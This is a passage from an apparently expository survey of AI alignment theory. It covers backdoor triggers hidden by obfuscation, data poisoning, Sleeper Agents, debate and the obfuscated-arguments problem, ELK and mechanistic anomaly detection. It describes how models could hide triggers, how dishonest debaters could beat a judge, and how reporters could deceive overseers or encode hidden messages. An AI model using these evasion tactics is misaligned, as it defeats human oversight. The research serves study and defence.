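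Obfuscation alone isn't enough to prove this, because it hides only the differences between programs that compute the same function, and f and f* disagree on the trigger. The proof also uses functions whose correct answer on the trigger looks like a coin toss to anyone who knows only the rest of the function, so the defender can't tell whether the answer it sees there is correct.

| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable? | Efficiently defendable? |
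|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, all inputs equally likely | Not known from random examples alone | Yes, with one evaluation |
| Shallow circuits | No, under a hardness assumption from number theory | Not known |
| All polynomial-size circuits | No, under the assumptions in the next column | No, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

Shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the input, are the main open case. A natural defence is to flag any input that sends an unusual combination of signals to some gate. Thomas Read found a counterexample in which a formula is altered on a single input, yet every gate still receives every combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs. Rewriting the formula before checking it might solve this, but nobody has shown that it works in general.

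### What the theorem rules out

According to the theorem, no efficient method can recognise triggers in every polynomial-size circuit. Unlike many of the claims in the previous section, the theorem also rules out partial success, since a defender who could reliably win 51% of games would contradict it. Requiring a random trigger strengthens this negative result, because the attacker wins even without choosing the trigger, but it weakens the positive results, because a real attacker may be able to choose.

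The attacker in the proof obfuscates the circuit on purpose, which a developer has no reason to do, so the theorem doesn't show that triggers are hard to recognise in the models developers train. A secure way of building AI systems could exist even if nobody could check a system supplied by an attacker.

The defender also sees only the finished function. In the proof, the attacker starts from a secret key, and a defender who had that key could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues point out that developers who worry about deceptive alignment can use the whole training process and its data. They suggest studying games where the defender learns more about how the attacker constructed the function, and ARC now plans to monitor training for this reason.

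The hardness assumptions are fairly well supported. Some constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation assume that noisy linear equations in 0s and 1s are hard to solve, and the best known algorithms for solving them have not improved in over 20 years, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026). Long-standing assumptions can still be false. OpenAI and Anthropic claim that their AI systems have disproved a different one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* (2026) reports that researchers have yet to verify the proofs. The theorem about circuits doesn't assume that hypothesis.

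### Does ordinary training hide triggers?

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the construction in the proof. It finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside a trained network. It is an open question whether this looser kind can defeat every efficient defender.

The October 2026 preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) answers part of this question. It considers attackers who tamper with training data so that a model misbehaves on every input that satisfies a secret rule. It proves that the rule can't be cryptographically hard to reconstruct if it affects training only through the labels on the examples. Training turns those labelled examples into a model that applies the rule to new inputs, so training is itself an efficient way to learn the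 rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get such a model too. It also follows that training can't put a rule into a model if no efficient algorithm can learn that rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all sixteen numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Guessing would be right half the time.

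| Secret rule | Attacker's model, accuracy on new lists | Defender's model, accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82–87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

The result depends on the defender having labelled examples, including some of triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers hard to find, and developers worried about deceptive alignment may never have seen one. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the randomness used in training. It doesn't show that anyone could find the rule by studying the weights without examples, which is closer to what ARC needs.

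Triggers can also arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. One proposed remedy is to mix ordinary, helpful conversations into the training data. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. The rate was 22.3% when it was told to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure code it was trained on. Models trained on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code also passed the standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

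These results support the worry about testing, but they aren't examples of the obstruction. The triggers were simple, and the researchers could guess them because they knew what was in the training data. That fits ARC's suggestion that information about training may help when the finished model is hard to interpret.

Even a known kind of trigger can be difficult to remove. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models. Training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the problem. One of the researchers later stressed that ordinary safety training had worked very well on small models (*Sleeper Agents*). The difference between small and large models suggests that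 these techniques may scale poorly, but it doesn't show that every technique would.

### Filters and the systems in use today

Developers who can't make a model secure might try to block harmful inputs and outputs instead. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that external filters weaker than the model they check can't guarantee safety for every model. The result leaves open whether developers can align the model itself, and it gives them a reason to try.

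The systems in use today don't meet the security requirement. Their training gives no worst-case guarantee, and tests miss failures even when nobody is attacking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then designed new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action. Some unwanted actions are benign failures in Christiano's sense and wouldn't violate his requirement. But if tests miss failures that turn up in ordinary use, they can't show that a system would withstand someone searching for its weaknesses.

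Such failures are not evidence of an obstruction, because the methods that produced these systems were never designed to work in the worst case. An attacker who breaks the Fast XOR cipher from the first section shows that this cipher is bad, but good ciphers may still exist. Failures would be more informative if researchers had built many systems to withstand the worst case and all had failed for the same reason. Even then, someone would have to explain why that reason applies to untried methods.

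## Debate between AI systems and the obfuscated arguments problem

In Christiano's failure story about human feedback, people approve a harmful plan because they can't see what is wrong with it. A second AI might be able to point out the flaw. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a training method called debate, in which one AI defends its answer to a question, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who wins. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole question, only the point on which the debate ends. Two years later, researchers found an obstruction, part of which has since been removed.

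*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on a library, the first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

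### What a limited judge can decide

According to a theorem in the 2018 proposal, a judge with only polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

To see why, suppose Alice claims that a program will be displaying "yes" after 2^100 steps. Nobody could check that many steps, but the program uses little memory, so its complete state at any moment is short enough to write down. Alice writes down what she says the state is halfway through. If her original claim is false, she must be wrong about the first half or the second half, and Bob says which. She then writes down the state in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After 100 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If Alice has told the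 truth throughout, Bob has no false half to choose, so she wins.

The judge can decide a debate after reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. It uses cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of the judge's own calculation and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. If the calculation uses about a million (2^20) logic gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name one. The judge reads those 20 bits, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

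Their main theorem covers debates in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. Such debates can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a class larger than PSPACE because it lets the computer use a hint of polynomial length, which must be the same for all inputs of a given size. The paper estimates that, ignoring a constant factor, around 20 bits are enough for an input of a million bits, whatever the problem. For an input of that size, the method still needs only about 43 bits if the judge's calculation takes n² gates for an input of n bits, and about 63 if it takes n³.

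Proving that a particular problem needs many more bits would be hard. A proof that a problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that the problem needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound of that kind so far is about 5n.

All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example, Alice has to know the program's state after 2^99 steps, and Bob has to know which half of her account is wrong. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and a debate can go wrong if the honest side can't find the mistake.

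### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people stood in for the AI debaters. Dishonest debaters found a strategy that honest ones couldn't beat. They split an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody could tell which one was false, even if both sides knew that one of them had to be. Barnes named this the obfuscated arguments problem, which is different from program obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the strategy emerged naturally in the experiments, which suggests that AI systems trained to win debates might find it too.

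Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But he would have to factor the number to identify a range that contains a factor, which cryptographers assume is hard, and Alice may not know the factors either.

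The same thing can happen with any claim that depends on many parts. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can only pick one at random, so 99 times out of 100 he picks a true one and Alice wins. If the false subclaim rests on another 100 subclaims, and the false one among those rests on 100 more, Bob has to guess right three times in a row to catch Alice, which happens in one debate in a million.

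The judge can't rely on Bob's claim that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any true argument. The results of the debates don't help much either, because Alice wins every time with a true argument and almost every time with an obfuscated one.

This obstruction depends on a hardness assumption, since Bob could find the false range if factoring were easy. It also depends on the debate rule that the critic must choose the false subclaim himself, and researchers were free to change that rule.

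### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed the first alternative, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. Alice must write out her entire argument, down to steps that a person could judge, so she can't hide a mistake in a part she hasn't written yet. Bob goes through the steps and points to any mistake he finds, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent who has far more.

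This solves the problem for arguments short enough to write out. Alice can't use her trick with the 600-digit number, since going through every possible factor would take far too long. But she can't use a true argument of that length either. In the programming example, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

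If each claim in an argument splits into 100 subclaims, the third level down has a million steps. Under these rules Alice has to write out all of them, whereas in the original form of debate the debaters follow a single path down through the levels. A method that adds this much work to every difficult task is unlikely to be competitive.

### Asking for probabilities

In 2025, the same three researchers introduced prover-estimator debate, which again lets the debaters look at only a small part of the argument. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to say which subclaim is false. He says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show where his estimates are wrong. A debate goes like this:

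1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and the protocol works out what this would mean for the claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
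5. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim as the claim.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The stakes grow by a constant factor each round. If Bob gives false probabilities early, he must either keep to them until they clash with human judgement or change them and become inconsistent. Either way, an honest Alice can win back more than she has lost.

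Take the 100 subclaims again, with one false. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each has a 99% chance of being true. Every random draw then makes the main claim false, as he predicted, and Alice gains nothing from it. She picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low. If the judge now decides whether it is true, she gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in the other 1%, so on average she gains

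0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Bob has defended himself against the obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. Alice could gain an advantage only if she knew more than he did about where the flaw was.

### Arguments that depend on every step

Bob can use the same tactic against some honest arguments. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, and Bob still says that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so Alice gains just 0.01 whichever subclaim she picks.

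The theorem therefore needs a condition called stability. Let ε be the largest chance that any single subclaim is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. A small ρ means a few mistakes can't overturn the argument.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 subclaims, all of them needed | 1 of 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
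| Majority of 99 studies, with 50 in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| Majority of 99 studies, with 66 in favour | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 59 |

The last column shows roughly how many debates developers would have to run on an argument with three such levels before training gave a useful signal. The first argument would require no fewer debates than guessing which subclaim is false at every level.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first, completeness, says that honesty pays. If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument with d levels, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. The second, soundness, limits what she can earn by giving wrong answers. For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, using not much more computation than she does, who keeps her average reward to at most

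(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can make smaller by computing more. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, she earns at most about 0.0031 plus η. Training that maximises her reward should therefore push her towards correct answers, and a reward below the expected level would warn developers that the training had failed.

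The protocol needs stable arguments for completeness but not for soundness. If an argument is unstable, the protocol can't tell whether it is true or obfuscated, so it rejects the argument either way. This makes the protocol less useful, because people lose a correct answer that the AI knew when the argument was true. It doesn't make the protocol less safe in the theorem's sense, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing by choosing an unstable argument. Rejecting unstable arguments works as long as developers treat a rejection as no answer, not as evidence that the claim is false. Otherwise, they might ignore a correct warning about a dangerous system because the argument for it was unstable.

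How much usefulness is lost depends on the subject. A mathematical proof fails if a single step is wrong, while a conclusion based on many separate experiments usually still holds if a few of them are flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and debate the rest. They also argue that people should distrust any argument that combines many uncertain human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong.

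The guarantee is useful only when each step has few subclaims, because Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 10^90 for a hundred, so the example above shows how the protocol works but lies far outside the range where the theorem is useful. Repeatedly splitting the hundred into halves doesn't help, because each split that needs both halves has ρ = 2, and seven such splits give 2^7 = 128, more than the number of subclaims.

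The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct him, because each step needs the true answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find him. Bob has to adapt to Alice's strategy, and he is guaranteed to succeed only on average over many questions. An attacker who can choose the question may find one where he fails, so the result falls short of the security requirement.

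The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the first version's main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the others. The new one uses the probability of each subclaim alone. When Bob says that exactly one of 100 true subclaims is false, he lowers the probability of each from 100% to 99%. But if the other 99 are true, his answer implies that the remaining one is false, so its conditional probability falls from 100% to 0%. The original definition only covered small changes in conditional probabilities, so it didn't limit the damage from an answer like this.

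Three researchers who joined the original team found the error by checking the proof, and they fixed it before anyone relied on the proof in a real system. Until then, the most promising response to the obfuscated arguments problem rested on a faulty theorem. This is a small example of the subtle errors that Christiano said might make him more pessimistic, though the general idea survived. It seems sensible to put limited trust in a new proof of this kind until people who didn't write it have worked through it.

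### Does the newest protocol reach a limit?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of her argument, and she loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that one. At the end, the judge decides whether Alice's last answer is right.

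Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the studies she counts on her side must then be wrong, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, or 1/ρ^d over d levels. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses if the judge makes no mistakes, so one loss is enough to expose her. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, and 300 debates would expose it more than 99% of the time.

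Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and his strategy doesn't depend on Alice's. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, so it is closer to the security requirement than a guarantee that holds only on average over many questions.

Li and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the number of human verdicts any such protocol needs. They assume that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for verdicts on the simplest subclaims, at the bottom of the argument. To reach the right conclusion at least 90% of the time, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.8 × ρ^d of these verdicts, even if they can see the whole structure of the argument. If they ask for fewer, there is some set of false subclaims they will miss too often, much as a program can miss the hidden string in the oracle result about P versus NP.

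The paper calls its protocol "instance optimal" because it matches this bound up to a constant factor. The bound applies only to one fixed way of splitting up the claim, in which no two subclaims at the bottom concern the same question. Alice may know another way with a lower ρ, so the bound doesn't limit every protocol. The bound counts the verdicts Bob needs as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where Bob does nearly all the checking and the judge settles a single step.

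The assumption about human judgement matters most. The proof of IP = PSPACE, which doesn't relativise, shows how much a protocol can gain by using the inner workings of a computation. Li and colleagues think doing this with human judgement is implausible, because it would require reading the "code" behind people's decisions. They leave open whether weaker knowledge of how people judge would help, or whether Bob could make more use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

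### Learning from the judge's verdicts

A protocol can reward every right answer and still fail as a training method if the models never discover which answers are right. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that earlier theory largely ignored this problem. The debaters they study don't initially know which arguments will convince the judge. They have to learn this from the verdicts, without ever seeing the true answers.

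In one example, the same yes-or-no question is asked repeatedly. Each time, the proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments. The first argument always leads to the true answer, while the second lets the responder decide the verdict. Against a perfect proposer, the responder loses every round whatever it does, so if its strategies are judged only by their worst case, they are all equally good, including agreeing with everything. A proposer that chooses at random has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument, and a responder that always agrees will then let the proposer win every round. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least a quarter of the number of rounds.

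Lechner and colleagues fix this by not counting the responder's losses in rounds he couldn't have won. He then has a reason to challenge weak arguments, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. But in another example, debaters who do as well as possible by this standard can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

They conclude that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. The second example is artificial, since it contains only one question whose answer the debaters don't already know. Cooperating debaters also both want to find the true answer, which developers can't take for granted. Two deceptive AIs could cooperate to mislead the judge, and setting them against each other is meant to prevent that.

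Their result about unreliable judges is more worrying. They construct problems on which debaters with a perfect judge would make at most some fixed number of mistakes, say 20. Each wrong verdict can then cause further mistakes in proportion to that limit. If each caused 20, a judge who was wrong in 1% of rounds could make the debaters wrong in 20% of them. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each question, the error rate falls to about the rate of wrong labels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that their protocol doesn't solve the problem of systematic human errors.

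Lechner and colleagues doubt the PSPACE results' assumption that AI systems will surpass people mainly through raw computation. They think an AI is more likely to have learned facts about the world that people haven't, and debate may not bring out all of that knowledge.

### Weak judges and stronger models

Experiments with language models test whether a weak judge makes better decisions after hearing from a critic, which is a simpler question than these theorems address. In some earlier studies, the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped just by passing on evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

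The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A program or an answer key can establish which answers are correct. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, the same model acting as a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

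| Task | Stronger model / judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
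| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

The first result fell to +7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. Approving wrong answers is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards a model for bad work.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once the critic had spoken, tending to treat the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. The figures in the last column come from cases where the judge's verdict was correct. The experiment can't show how much each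 condition matters, because it covered only five pairs and both conditions failed together in two of them.

Replacing the critic with a second independent consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit probably came from the criticism and not from the extra computation. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs where debate helped. This is encouraging for developers who want a check that takes little computation, but the theorems concern debates with many levels, and the debates in this experiment gained almost nothing from a second round. The models also weren't trained to win debates, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would teach them to produce obfuscated arguments, as human debaters did in 2020.

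To be scalable, debate must keep working as the debaters become increasingly more capable than the judge. Joshua Engels and three colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees, using four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code, and war games. They measured ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

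Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, where people oversee a slightly stronger AI, which helps to oversee a stronger one, and so on. Small failure rates compound in such a chain. If, for illustration, each step worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, a ten-step chain would work about 60% of the time and a twenty-step chain about 36%. For a chain to stay reliable however long it grew, later steps would have to be more reliable than earlier ones, even though they involve more capable systems.

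## Getting a model to report what it knows

Debate lets people check an AI's arguments, but an AI may also know things that never come up in an argument. The same worry applies to iterated amplification, a related method in which people judge an AI's work with the help of AI assistants, use those judgements to train better assistants, and repeat. Christiano came to see this as the most severe difficulty for both methods. His attempts to get around it led to a fairly precise problem that researchers have worked on since 2021. Nobody has solved that problem in the worst case or shown that it has no solution.

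### Knowledge that people can't check

In *My research methodology*, Christiano tells a story in which iterated amplification fails. An AI learns to predict the world from a large collection of videos. Training searches a huge number of possible models of physics and keeps one that works. That model can predict events no camera shows, such as what program a computer is running, and businesses would pay for those predictions. Assistants could explain the model to people if they could retrace the search in small pieces. But the search was far larger than anything an assistant can do while answering a question, and it produced too many intermediate results to store.

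Developers who refuse to use a model that nobody can check lose to competitors who use it. But if they do use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view take over the cameras and stage a convincing scene, as in the failure story about human feedback.

The dilemma depends on assistants being unable to reach the same knowledge with similar resources. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, support this with an example from biology. They think a future system that can explain why each protein folds as it does could easily take far more resources to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. That seems plausible, but it is based on intuition rather than measurement.

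Christiano's next proposal was imitative generalization. According to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, the goal is for the people overseeing a model to have all the knowledge that the model has. Developers search for information z that a person could learn (probably with AI help) and use to make the predictions himself. In simplified form, they look for the z that maximises

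log₂ P(z) + log₂ P(data | z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find z, and P(data | z) is the probability that someone who has learned z gives to the observed data.

This can fail if the best z describes the world in terms of atoms. To find the diamond in that description, people also need to know which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. Suppose adding a passage that explains this makes z a million times less plausible, which lowers the first term by about 20. If people can already predict the video from the atoms, the passage doesn't improve their predictions, so the second term stays the same and the search drops the passage. People end up with information that predicts the video perfectly but doesn't tell them whether the diamond is still there.

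### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A part of the AI that they call the predictor predicts the video each plan would produce. Like the AI in Christiano's human feedback story, this AI looks for plans whose predicted videos people would rate highly, so it might pick one that tampers with the camera or replaces the diamond with a fake.

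If the predictor correctly predicts the picture after such a theft, it must in some sense have worked out that the theft happens. The task is to train an extra part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A solution has to work however the predictor reasons, and training the AI with a reporter can take only slightly more computation than training it without one.

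Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. They don't define knowledge exactly, but every proposal so far has failed in cases where they think nobody would seriously dispute that all three conditions hold.

At least two very different reporters would pass the obvious form of training, which uses situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. To describe these reporters, Christiano and colleagues assume that people and the predictor each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

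The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports its location in the person's terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No |
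| A robber leaves a fake that nobody could detect | No | Yes |

The training data can cover only the first two rows, because people would give the wrong answer in the third. Both reporters get every training example right, so training could produce either one. If people mislabel one example in a thousand, the human simulator fits the labels slightly better, because it copies their mistakes.

### Four proposals

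Developers could try to get correct answers about situations that would fool most people by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and label the results. If she exploits one of a hundred software flaws and the observers happen to check three others, only she knows the right answer. A reporter that copied the observers would then do worse than the direct translator. But training could produce a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would pass this training and still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but this helps only up to a point if training a predictor is a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge.

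Another approach is to penalise complex reporters. The human simulator needs a whole model of human thinking, while the direct translator needs something like a dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model of human thinking takes 10 million bits. The dictionary might take 1 million bits for a small predictor and 100 million for a larger one that models the world as atoms. The human simulator stays about the same size, so with the larger predictor the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

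Christiano and colleagues also consider rewarding reporters that answer from an early stage of the predictor's computation. The predictor usually computes that a robber has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show an hour later, so the direct translator should be able to answer sooner. The counterexample is a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if he can do it unnoticed. After the tampering, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, although the robber may not have decided whether to take it. Suppose a reporter answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It answers sooner than the direct translator, but it misses the theft.

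The fourth proposal checks whether answers are consistent across situations. Suppose two robberies are almost identical, except that in one the robber's fake screen rips and gives him away. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks suspicious. But a reporter might learn to give whatever answers pass the checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. With a large enough predictor, cheating might also take less work than translating. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may give honesty a big enough advantage.

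### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions in early 2022. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could win $5,000 to $50,000 without solving the problem, as long as it handled every counterexample described so far and ARC would need a new one to defeat it. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, with $70,000 going to eight of the proposals. There were 197 proposals by the end, and ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

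The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers contain information about the world, so they should help. But a reporter could also use its answers as a code. Where people can't tell whether something is true, the reporter can answer either way, so its answers to twenty such questions could encode any of about a million messages. Entrants added consistency checks to prevent this. ARC then had to imagine details that the checks leave open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

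Others hoped to recognise a human simulator by the model of human thinking it contains, which another program should be able to reuse to predict people. Program obfuscation, the tool behind the theorem about hidden triggers, defeats this idea. Training could select an obfuscated human simulator if it is still simpler than the direct translator, and nobody could extract its model of human thinking.

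Another prizewinning idea was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and adjust the reporter a little each time. The first predictor might be simple enough for honesty to be the easiest policy, and small adjustments might then preserve it. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The method fails if some predictor in the series begins to use a second, quite different way of predicting. An honest reporter would then have to learn to translate the second method from scratch, and it could be easier to add a human simulator for that part.

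ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, several of which contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the entries were more similar to each other than it had expected. This suggests that the more obvious ideas are running out. It is weak evidence about whether a solution exists, though, because the entrants had read the same report and had only a few weeks.

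Most of the counterexamples assume that the predictor is so large or alien that predicting what people will believe is easier than translating what the predictor knows. This shared assumption is a step towards the general failure story that Christiano hopes for when no method works. But nobody has shown that such a predictor would defeat every method, so it isn't an obstruction. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they no longer knew whether there was any fundamental difficulty or just a series of technical problems with particular approaches.

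Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The three authors were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving the problem or clearly explaining why it is hard. By then, ARC had moved almost entirely to one approach.

### Checking why the diamond appears safe

The new approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, examines why the predictor expects the diamond to appear on camera, instead of relying on a reporter to put the predictor's knowledge into words. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes that developers collect cases where the diamond appears safe and nobody has tampered with anything, find an explanation for the predictor's expectation in those cases, and check whether it also covers each new case. Normally, the picture stays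 the same because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the picture still stays the same, but this explanation no longer applies.

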